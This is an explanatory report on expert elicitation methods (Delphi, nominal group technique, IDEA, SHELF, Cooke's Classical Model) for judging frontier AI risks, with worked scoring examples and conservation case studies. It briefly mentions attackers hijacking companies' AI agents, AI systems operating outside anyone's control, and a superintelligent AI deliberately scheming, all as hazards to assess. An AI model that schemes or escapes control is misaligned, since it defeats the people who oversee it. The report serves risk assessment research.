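# Structured and open-ended expert elicitation for identifying risks from frontier AI

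## What is expert elicitation, and what makes it structured or open-ended?

Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people for their judgment on a question that data cannot yet answer. Regulators and scientists use it in fields from nuclear safety to conservation, and AI developers, governments and researchers now use it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A structured exercise has set questions, a set order of steps and a stated rule for combining the answers. In an open-ended workshop, the experts choose what to raise, and the result is a discussion, a list or a report. Organisers usually want experts to identify dangers that nobody has listed yet and to estimate the probabilities of those already listed. A format that is good for one of these tasks may be poor for the other.

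### One hazard, two questions

Criminals already use AI to help write malware, which is software built to break into or damage other people's computers. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an attack on 3 June in which someone logged in to a company network with stolen credentials and ran an AI-written script. The script mapped the network and listed its users and computers in spreadsheets.

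Organisers can ask experts to list what else could go wrong. An expert might reply that the same AI system could write convincing scam emails in a language the criminals do not speak, or that attackers could hijack the AI agents a company uses to run its own network. Organisers can also ask how likely the malware hazard is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a precise version of that question: given the hardest coding task a model can solve, how likely is it that a cybercrime group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware? The expert answers with a number and preferably says how sure they are of it.

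A hazard is something that could cause harm, whatever its probability. A risk is a hazard considered together with its probability and the severity of its harm. Hazard identification means listing hazards before estimating their probability. Usage varies, however. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) collects several definitions of "risk" from international standards, including "the possibility that an undesired event will occur". Much of the AI literature also uses "risk identification" to mean hazard identification.

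The distinction settles some disagreements about what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a system is safe, treats hazard identification as the first step in all safety management and finds current practice in frontier AI inconsistent. It raises the question of whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any AI system, or only in a superintelligent one that is deliberately scheming. By the definition above, such a goal is a hazard wherever it could cause harm. The system's capability affects the probability and severity of that harm, which are part of the estimate.

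### Why ask people at all?

Expert opinion can be useful even though developers test their models constantly, because the tests mostly measure what a model can do, and harm depends on much more than that. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "evaluation gap" for a related problem, which is that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

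A coding test can show whether an AI model can write malware, but not whether that malware would run on a defended computer, and the gap between the two can be wide. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples with some link to AI, collected by analysts at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found 12 of the samples on machines that the company protects. Most of the others were demonstration code, security tests or ordinary malware that used an AI brand name. The records from those machines end in June 2025, a long time ago in this field, and cover only the company's own customers.

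Some harms also have no precedent, so there are no past cases to count. Murray and colleagues give the example of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. They argue that early estimates of such risks must rely heavily on experts, and point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert elicitation to assess the risks of nuclear power plants. Experts may disagree, however. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes a lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technical change.

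Elicitation is less useful where good measurements exist. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe an OECD project that asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. The experts kept citing published test results for AI systems to justify their ratings, so the project began using such results directly and kept expert ratings for areas that had none.

### What makes an estimate good?

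Expert judgments should be accurate, well calibrated and informative, but an expert can have one of these properties without the others. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) defines all three for experts who give a best estimate and an interval around it. Accuracy is how close the best estimate is to what happened. Calibration is how well an expert's stated confidence matches how often the judgments prove right. If an expert gives 80% intervals on many questions, about 80% of them should contain the truth. Informativeness is how narrow the intervals are, since a narrower interval rules out more values.

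The table below adapts an illustration by Hemming and colleagues, with made-up numbers. Four imaginary experts estimate how many intrusions using AI-written malware a national agency will record next year. The true figure turns out to be 40. The fourth column shows how each expert performed on ten similar questions.

| Expert | Best estimate | 80% interval | Intervals containing the truth, out of 10 | Verdict |
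|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 30 to 58 | 8 | Accurate, calibrated and informative |
| B | 65 | 5 to 150 | 8 | Calibrated but vague |
| C | 90 | 80 to 100 | 2 | Inaccurate and overconfident |
| D | 38 | 37 to 39 | 3 | Accurate but overconfident |

Expert D made the best single guess of the four, and the miss hardly matters on this question. But D's intervals contain the truth three times in ten, so anyone who plans for the worst case inside them will regularly face something worse. B is honest about not knowing, but a range of 5 to 150 barely helps an agency decide how many investigators to hire.

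Ten questions are also too few to judge an expert reliably. An expert whose 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time will score six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight by chance.

For yes-or-no events, where the expert gives a single probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is (p − o)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. (Brier's original version adds the same term for the opposite outcome, which doubles all these figures.)

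The Brier score rewards telling cases apart as well as calibration. For example, forecasters might estimate the probability that AI-written malware will get into each of ten companies' networks this year. If it gets into three, a forecaster who said 30% for every company scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each of those three and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on each of the other seven, for an average of 0.21. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these ten, because 30% of the "30%" events happened, but hasn't distinguished the companies in danger from the rest. Another forecaster who said 80% for the three and 10% for the rest gets a better (lower) average of 0.019.

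The score also rewards honesty. If an expert believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. The score is much less useful for rare catastrophes. If one expert gives a disaster a 1% probability, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. Their scores differ by less than 0.0001, even though they disagreed tenfold about the danger.

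### The choices that make up structure

"Structured" covers several separate choices, and an organiser can make each of them without the others.

The organiser must first decide who sets the questions. Giving every expert the same questions makes their answers comparable if they all interpret the questions the same way, but often they don't. In the OECD project, some experts rated whether an AI system could answer the specific test questions they were shown, while others treated those questions as a sample of some broader ability.

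Another design choice is whether experts give their first answers in private. Privacy keeps people from deferring to the group or to a dominant colleague. But discussion is useful too, because one expert may know of a result that the others haven't seen. For this reason, Baret and colleagues wanted more interaction than a classic Delphi study allows. If experts learn from each other, the organiser has to decide whether they may revise their answers.

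The experts' answers also have to be combined into one, a step called aggregation. The group can talk until it agrees, or the organiser can apply a formula, such as a simple average or one that gives more weight to experts with better track records.

The last choice, and the one that matters most for finding hazards, is whether experts may add items of their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate a fixed list of 24 kinds of AI risk. The list was broad, since it came from a review that had sorted 1,725 documented risks, but the way the survey framed the risks still affected the answers. One of the 24 was harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no category for that, so the team told experts to adapt the one for human rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected doubts about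 the framing, not a judgment of the risk's importance. The team left those ratings out of its main figures.

Four common formats combine these choices differently. The table gives their typical forms.

| Choice | Free workshop | Semi-structured interview | Survey | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | Mostly the experts | The organiser prepares topics, then follows up on what the expert raises | The organiser | The organiser |
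| Are first answers private? | No | Yes, from other experts | Yes | Yes |
| Do experts talk to one another? | Yes | No | No | Only in writing, through the organiser |
| Do they revise? | Informally, as they talk | Rarely | No | Yes, over several rounds |
| How do many answers become one result? | Agreement, or a rapporteur's summary | The organiser looks for common themes | A formula, usually an average | A formula, sometimes with a test for agreement |
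| Can experts add items? | Yes | Yes | Only in a comment box, if there is one | In some versions, usually in the first round |

A semi-structured interview is open-ended in that an expert can raise anything, but the experts don't hear one another. This avoids group pressure and also loses whatever they might have worked out together.

Many exercises mix structured and open-ended elements, and their names can mislead, so it helps to check what the experts did at each step before judging what an exercise can show. Murray and colleagues called their exercise a workshop, but it had a set question, individual first estimates and a round of revision, following a protocol called IDEA. The OECD project called most of its trials a modified Delphi. Experts filled in a survey, met online for three hours and could then change their ratings. In the meeting they often explained how they would now answer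 differently, but they did not go back to the survey afterwards. The recorded ratings therefore stayed the same, and the project had to take the experts' changes of mind from the discussion.

### Why lists and estimates need different tests

Risk managers already treat identifying risks and analysing them as separate stages. Koessler and Schuett list scenario analysis and risk taxonomies under identification, and Delphi under analysis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise puts expert consultation under identification and Delphi under analysis. These groupings reflect how people use the methods, but they aren't evidence that Delphi panels miss hazards or that workshops produce bad probabilities.

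Anyone can score a probability estimate by comparing it with the result once the event has happened or failed to happen, but that can mean a long wait. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm up to 2030, and they warn that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Some questions may never resolve. If experts estimate what a criminal group could do with a hypothetical model, there may never be such a group with such a model to observe.

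A list of hazards has no score of this kind. A hazard counts whatever its probability, so a list is not wrong if a hazard on it never causes harm. Reviewers can judge a list only by what it contains and what it misses. It is fairly easy to check whether the items are distinct, specific and new. Omissions are harder to find, because reviewers need something to compare the list with, such as another group's list or an incident that nobody had foreseen. A list may be short because the system is safe or because the search was poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses: finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources.

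Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the other. A panel could be perfectly calibrated on all 24 items on a list and miss a harmful one that isn't listed, while a workshop could identify that hazard but misjudge its probability by a factor of a hundred. Testing calibration also requires many questions whose answers will soon be known, and so far there have been fewer of these about frontier AI than in other fields. For example, Hemming and colleagues asked about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, where regular monitoring soon provided the answers.

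## How do the main structured protocols work?

People make predictable mistakes when they estimate things they don't know, and working in groups introduces others. Most steps in structured protocols are there to prevent particular mistakes.

Anchoring is a bias in which a person's answer stays too close to a number they already have in mind. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on training courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was to have counted more than 2 million. About 90 people saw the 8 million question first, and about 90 saw the 2 million question first. Those who started with the larger number gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions.

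Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely because examples come easily to mind. Overconfidence can be severe. O'Hagan mentions studies in which perhaps only 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. In groups, people may also defer to senior or forceful colleagues, and groupthink may limit everyone to ideas the others will accept.

### Delphi

Delphi began in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes the first exercise. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The experts answered anonymously, and their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range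 narrowed to between 167 and 360.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the aim as the most reliable consensus that a group of experts can offer. A typical exercise goes like this:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, and the organiser tells nobody whose answer is whose.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them.
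3. The experts answer again and may change their minds. The organiser can repeat the last two steps several times.
4. The organiser takes a statistic, such as the median of the final answers, as the group's answer.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, described how each of these features addresses a fault of ordinary meetings. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. Controlled feedback cuts out "noise", the talk that has little to do with the question. A statistical result eases the pressure to conform, because nobody has to endorse the final figure.

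*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organiser works out the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, and invites anyone outside it to defend their answer or reconsider. If seven experts say 5, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 200, the middle half runs from 10 to 30, so the organiser turns to the experts who said 5 and 200. This lets the group hear what an outlier knows, but an expert who would rather not write a defence can move towards the middle instead.

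Answers usually converge, as Dalkey (1968) found at RAND in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, but that doesn't make them accurate. In the bomb exercise, the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2, but nobody ever learned whether the true answer lay in the final range.

Organisers also disagree about how much convergence is enough. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports definitions of consensus that range from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority has a version of Delphi that needs no such definition, because experts give probability distributions instead of single figures and the organiser averages them after a fixed number of rounds. Its first attempt went badly. According to O'Hagan, the organisers emailed detailed instructions, and the answers showed that the experts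 had not read or not understood them.

### The nominal group technique

The management researchers André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published the nominal group technique in 1971. It is called "nominal" because the members sit together without talking for much of the session, so they are a group in name only. In the standard form, members are first asked for ideas, whereas the other protocols in this section usually start by asking for numbers. This makes the technique a natural choice for finding hazards.

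A facilitator reads out a question, such as what could go wrong if hospitals let an AI system prescribe drugs. Everyone writes down answers in silence before hearing anyone else's, so the first idea voiced can't set the direction for the rest. The facilitator then goes round the table, taking one idea at a time from each person and adding it to a shared list until nobody has any left. Taking turns stops talkative members from filling the list alone and means shy ones don't have to compete to speak. The group then discusses the items, mainly to make sure everyone understands them. Finally, each member privately ranks the items and the facilitator adds up the results, so nobody has to vote against a colleague in public.

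The vote helps set priorities, but it can rank an unusual hazard low. Suppose seven people each give 5 points to the item they find most important, 4 to the next, and so on down to 1. A hazard that one member puts first and nobody else ranks gets 5 points out of a possible 35. An organiser who wants to find new hazards should therefore keep the whole list, not only the top.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues trace it to requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity (keeping out harmful pests and diseases). It is essentially a two-round Delphi in which the experts talk to each other between rounds.

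In the first round, experts investigate the questions and answer them privately. They may consult anyone except the other participants. The guide advises organisers to hold back background data until the discussion, because experts may anchor on it. A question about a quantity has four parts, in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
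4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts who start with the extremes have to think about how the number could turn out very low or very high before they have a best guess to anchor on. The word "plausible" discourages uselessly wide bounds. The fourth part is less common, since many organisers fix the confidence level themselves and ask for, say, a 90% interval. IDEA's developers let experts choose the level because Speirs-Bridge and colleagues had found in 2010 that this reduces overconfidence.

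Experts who choose different levels produce intervals that nobody can compare directly, so the organiser rescales them all to one level, usually 80% or 90%. Let B be the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the expert's confidence and S the common level. The new bounds are:

Lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

Upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

For example, an expert asked about next year's AI-malware intrusions might give a lowest value of 20, a highest of 50, a best guess of 30 and 60% confidence that the true number falls within that range. To rescale this to an 80% interval, the organiser keeps the best guess at 30 and multiplies its distance from each bound by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower bound becomes 30 − 10 × 1.33 = 16.7 and the upper bound becomes 30 + 20 × 1.33 = 56.7.

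The formula is crude. It makes the interval grow in proportion to confidence, but on a bell curve the 80% interval is about 1.52 times as wide as the 60% interval, which would widen the interval in this example to about 15 to 60. It can also produce impossible values, such as a negative number of intrusions, which the organiser has to cut off. Hemming and colleagues defend it as easy to explain and say fitting curves instead makes little difference to the discussion. Experts who dislike their rescaled interval can change it in the second round.

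The organiser then shows everyone a graph of all the estimates under code names, which makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a senior one. A facilitator asks about the differences, with questions such as "What could happen to make the number so high?" The experts share evidence and often discover that they have read the question differently. They then answer again privately, and the organiser averages the results. Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, see the lack of pressure to reach consensus as a main advantage of averaging.

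If the question is whether a single event will happen, experts give only their lowest, highest and best estimates of its probability. A fourth part would ask how confident they are in those estimates, which already express their confidence.

### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, also starts with private judgments, but the experts then settle on one probability distribution together. In July 2014 O'Hagan, one of its developers, facilitated a one-day SHELF workshop with five experts on how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. The experts started on that question at 14:15, because training, a practice exercise and a review of the evidence had taken up the morning.

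The evidence review is meant to counter availability bias. Before a workshop, the organisers compile the relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts add anything missing. With the dossier in front of them, the experts are less likely to rely on whatever they read last. They also have to agree on an exact definition of the quantity they are estimating.

Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value is just outside it. If they wouldn't suspect a mistake in the report, they should widen the range, which helps against overconfidence. Each expert then gives a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Because they already have both ends of the range in mind, the two anchors should pull this estimate in opposite directions. Finally, they give the quartiles, which divide each half into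 two equally likely parts.

SHELF's developers prefer quartiles to more extreme quantiles because people find small probabilities hard to judge. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine they were taxi drivers who had to get a passenger to Heathrow Airport on time. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was a single small sample, but if people treat "95%" and "almost sure" as the same thing, their 95% intervals are hard to interpret. That would be awkward for the Classical Model, in which experts have to judge 5% and 95% quantiles.

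The facilitator now reveals all the judgments, with curves fitted to them, and asks the experts to explain their differences. A good facilitator draws out quiet members and stops the group from giving an argument double weight because two people made it. The experts then consider what distribution a "rational impartial observer" could reasonably hold after seeing all the evidence and hearing the whole discussion. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, explain that this neutral viewpoint helps experts set aside bias, personal investment and friction with colleagues. An expert can keep a private opinion and still accept that the observer would give some credit to the other side. Finally, the group checks the implications of the chosen distribution and adjusts it if they look wrong.

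Users of IDEA tend to distrust this goal and prefer to leave disagreements visible. In their reef study, Hemming and colleagues object that international conservation and climate bodies ask for consensus without saying how to reach it, and that people may wrongly conclude that every elicitation should aim for it. O'Hagan would ask whose belief an average represents, since it may be no one's. A decision-maker can at least treat the observer's distribution as what one reasonable person might believe. But O'Hagan also accepts that a group's "consensus" may be a compromise, and Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution too narrow.

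O'Hagan advises against inviting experts who hold their opinions too firmly, and suggests that they could send their views in writing instead. Excluding them from the discussion makes agreement easier, but the group could lose someone who would have kept warning of a danger that the others dismissed.

### The Classical Model

Roger Cooke published the Classical Model in 1991. The organiser tests experts on seed questions and gives more weight to the estimates of those who do well. The weighting is meant to counter our habit of trusting people for their status, which is a poor guide to how well they judge uncertainty. The experts don't debate their estimates or revise them after seeing other people's.

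For each question, an expert gives three numbers called quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.

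The organiser counts how many true values fell in each bin and measures how far the result is from those percentages. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. Let s be the share of true values in a bin and p the share expected there. The measure is called relative information:

I = the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

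Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds zero. I is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more. The organiser multiplies I by twice the number of seed questions and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which is used to judge how large a mismatch could arise by chance. The distribution has three degrees of freedom because any three of the shares determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so higher scores are better.

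Here is the calculation for two imaginary experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| Step | Expert E | Expert F |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Shares | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Outer two bins | 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139 | 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.075 |
| Inner two bins | 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094 | 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.324 |
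| Relative information, I | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| 2 × 10 × I | 0.89 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |

E's score is the highest possible on ten questions, because ten true values can't divide into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. F is overconfident. The truth was outside F's 90% intervals on six of the ten questions, and a calibrated expert would score that badly only about twice in a thousand tests. The score also penalizes bias. If all ten true values fall between an expert's 5% and 50% quantiles, every 90% interval contains the truth, but the expert scores only about 0.001 because the guesses are consistently too high.

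Wide intervals can be well calibrated, so the organiser also computes an information score. For each question, the organiser finds the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. Let r be the share of the extended range that a bin takes up. The score for the question is the sum over the bins of p × ln(p/r), and an expert's information score is the average over all seed questions. Suppose the extended range is 0 to 100. If E's quantiles are 20, 30 and 50, the bins take up 20%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the range, and the score is 0.86. If F's are 25, 30 and 40, the interval is half as wide and the score is 1.46.

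An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, scaled so that all the weights add up to one. If E's and F's information scores also average 0.86 and 1.46 over all ten questions, E gets 0.83 × 0.86 = 0.71 and F gets 0.0018 × 1.46 = 0.0026. After scaling, E has 99.6% of the weight and F has 0.4%. F's narrower intervals barely help, because F's information score is only 1.7 times E's, while E's calibration score is about 460 times F's.

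Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the organiser tries different values, combines the remaining experts' distributions each time, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The organiser then uses the cut-off that produces the highest combined score. Any cut-off between 0.0018 and 0.83 would remove F.

Such large differences in weight rest on few questions. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The chi-squared calculation also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If they all ask about the same indicator in different regions, one surprise can push every true value into the same bin and give a good expert a very poor score. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should fail 5% of calibrated experts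 failed up to 68% of them. Calleo estimates that in three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

### How the answers become one

The combined estimate can be several times higher under one aggregation rule than under another. If five experts estimate the probability of some accident this year at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 40%, the mean is 9.2% and the median is 2%.

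| Rule | Group's answer | Influence of the expert who said 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 9.2% | Accounts for most of the answer |
| Median | 2% | The same as if they had said 3% |
| Performance weighting | Anywhere from 1% to 40% | Depends on their score on the seed questions |
| Agreement by discussion | Whatever the group settles on | Depends on how well they argue and who listens |

Whether the median or the average is better depends on whether an outlying expert knows something the others don't. In an example from the IDEA guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one said 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate raised the average to 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14, so the median of the first estimates would have been much closer than their average.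 With a hazard that few people have thought about, however, the outlier may be the only one who is right, and the median would hide the warning. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to discuss outliers and remove only those that are clearly wrong.

Equal weighting needs no seed questions and gives the organiser no chance to favour anyone. Performance weighting uses evidence of skill, but the organiser first has to find good seed questions. This is harder when experts estimate the probabilities of events. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) explains that organisers then need many more seed questions, because the scores are less stable, and that they often use none.

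When experts give whole distributions, an organiser also has to choose between averaging their quantiles and averaging the distributions themselves. Suppose one expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 10, 20 and 30, and another's are 70, 80 and 90. Averaging the quantiles gives 40, 50 and 60, which makes the group look fairly sure of a range that neither expert believes in. Averaging the distributions puts half the probability around 20 and half around 80, with a 90% interval of about 11 to 89, so the disagreement remains visible. Cooke's method averages distributions. IDEA's organisers usually average quantiles, which is quicker and needs no fitted curves, though the IDEA guide cites two large studies in which this did worse.

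A less common method multiplies the experts' distributions together. Williams and colleagues point out that if one expert gives a value zero probability, the combined distribution must do so too. One expert who is certain that a disaster is impossible could therefore overrule everyone else.

Discussion can reveal problems that a formula can't detect, such as two experts basing their answers on the same paper, but it also allows group pressure. SHELF did best when Williams and colleagues tried several methods, but they used a single panel of only three experts. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) say they know of no experiment large enough to show which of IDEA, SHELF and the Classical Model works best.

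### Where the questions come from

All these procedures start after someone has chosen the questions. Hanea, Hemming and Nane write that before an elicitation, someone must define the decision, set the objectives, build a model of the problem and identify its variables. Their advice on protocols assumes this work is complete. Even the members of a nominal group, who are free to name any hazard they like, are answering a question the facilitator wrote.

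Choosing what to ask also takes expert judgment and is much harder to structure. Hanea, Hilton and colleagues (2022), in *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, modelled the spread of *Bonamia ostreae*, an oyster parasite, in New Zealand. In a series of workshops, experts first identified what affects its spread. The team then used IDEA to estimate more than 100 parameters of the resulting model.

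The team considers only the second stage, the estimates, structured and calls the first "semistructured". By its definition, a structured protocol must ask about things that someone could in principle measure and have a way to check the experts' answers against reality. The estimates met these requirements, but the team considers it impossible to check the experts' account of how the parasite spreads in this way. The team also had no way to average descriptions, so the experts had to aim for consensus. Any influence that nobody mentioned in the workshops would never have become a parameter, however carefully the experts estimated the others.

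## What has conservation learned about experts' estimates?

Conservation is a useful test of expert judgment because many of its decisions rest on experts' estimates, which monitoring can later check. Such checks are rare, but Bennett, Haslem and colleagues (2023) report one in *We rely on expert predictions to guide conservation*. They asked eight experienced ornithologists to predict which birds a survey would detect at 20 replanted sites on farms in western Victoria, Australia. Each ornithologist had details of every site, such as its size and when it was planted, and a list of more than 100 species known from the district.

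The surveys recorded an average of 19 species per site, while the averages predicted by individual ornithologists ranged from 15 to 45. Combining their predictions reduced the variation and did much better than picking species at random, but the result still differed strongly from the surveys, partly because the experts made some of the same mistakes. They expected too many of the large, conspicuous birds that people see on farms, such as galahs, and too few small woodland birds. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that everyone shares. This shared error could affect policy, because replanting is supposed to help woodland birds, and managers who believed the experts would undervalue it.

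### The Great Barrier Reef study

Hemming and colleagues ran a larger test using the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and revise them privately, and the revised estimates are then averaged. They invited 305 people in February 2016, and 76 completed the first round. Most had a background in ecology, but they also included epidemiologists, fisheries managers and specialists in decision-making. The team divided them at random into eight groups of nine or ten. After an introductory conference call, the groups worked entirely by email. They had ten days for discussion, and a facilitator circulated each group's comments daily.

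The 14 questions were about what monitoring would record on the reef over the following months. Seven concerned living things, such as the commercial catch of coral trout, and seven concerned physical conditions, such as wind speed and water temperature. By October the team had answers to 13. It dropped the question about stranded turtles because the counting method had changed during the study. Eighteen people withdrew after round one, mostly because they were too busy, which left 58 in groups of five to nine.

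To score the best estimates, the team rescaled all the answers to each question so that the lowest best estimate became 0 and the highest became 1. The error on a question is the absolute value of log₁₀((x + 1)/(b + 1)), where b is a person's rescaled estimate and x is the rescaled truth. A person's score is their average error over all questions, ranging from 0 (perfect) to about 0.31 (the worst possible).

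Groups did better than individuals in both rounds. From round one to round two, the median error score fell from 0.042 to 0.035 for individuals and from 0.032 to 0.027 for groups. But a large mistake can still get a low score on this scale. The true density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef was 0.14, and at least one person's first answer was about 60. That answer stretches the scale so far that a guess of 4, nearly 30 times too high, has an error of only about 0.03, close to the typical group's score. Monitoring staff treat a density of 0.22 as the start of an outbreak. The team therefore also worked out how large a change would have to be to matter on each question. The median improvement among individuals exceeded that threshold on 10 of the 13 questions.

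The median group's 80% intervals contained the truth for nine of 13 questions (69%) in round one and ten (77%) in round two. The typical width of the intervals stayed the same, so the improvement did not come from vaguer answers. But a perfectly calibrated group would score nine or fewer about one time in four, so the data can't show whether the groups were overconfident to begin with. The eight groups also answered the same questions, so one unexpected change on the reef could make all their intervals miss the truth.

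The individual revisions are stronger evidence. Of the 44 people who changed any best estimates, 36 became more accurate overall. Of the 45 who changed their intervals, 25 became better calibrated and 8 became worse. People typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates, but about two thirds of those changes were towards the truth. The group averages moved towards the truth only about half the time, but six of the eight groups still became more accurate because their gains were larger than their losses.

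Some of the biggest improvements came from people who had initially misunderstood a question. Two questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies that collected the data had checked the wording, and the facilitator clarified them between rounds. Discussion may have helped too, but the study had no control group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion, so second thoughts alone could explain the gain. No group met in an open workshop, so the study can't show that IDEA works better than one. The organisers also took their topics from an official report on the reef, so they didn't test whether participants would have identified a threat nobody had asked about.

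The reef also had years of monitoring data. Some participants fitted a trend to these data and stayed close to it, which worked fairly well here. Hemming and colleagues doubt that it would work if conditions moved far outside the record. Something like this happened during the study, when news of widespread coral bleaching broke. Participants tended to raise their estimates, although the reefs they were asked about were in the cooler south and many of the reports concerned the north. The team suspects availability bias, though raising the estimates may have been a sensible response to new evidence.

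### Can organisers spot the best experts in advance?

Organisers usually choose experts by reputation. Hemming and colleagues point out that the international guidelines for assessing extinction risk even allow a single expert's opinion to determine how uncertain an estimate is. In their study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy in any of five subject areas. Academic titles and having advised on the reef before made no clear difference. The team had also asked participants to nominate experts, as well as "novices" who might have some insight. The most accurate and best-calibrated people had not been nominated as either.

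The clearest difference was between men and women. Women's 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time and men's 61%, although the women's intervals were slightly wider. Participants had nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the researchers don't know how many men and women work in the field, so the nominations may reflect its make-up. They also compared people on many other characteristics, so the difference between men's and women's intervals needs confirming in other studies.

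Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested more directly whether reputation predicts performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in fields such as ecology, biosecurity and medicine. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well each person, including themselves, would answer a set of factual questions. They then answered five to ten questions, saw and discussed one another's estimates, and answered again.

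The experts agreed closely about who would do well. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. The next table correlates colleagues' ratings with each expert's errors. A negative correlation means that highly rated experts tended to be closer to the truth.

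| Workshop | Experts compared | Questions | Correlation in round one | Correlation in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
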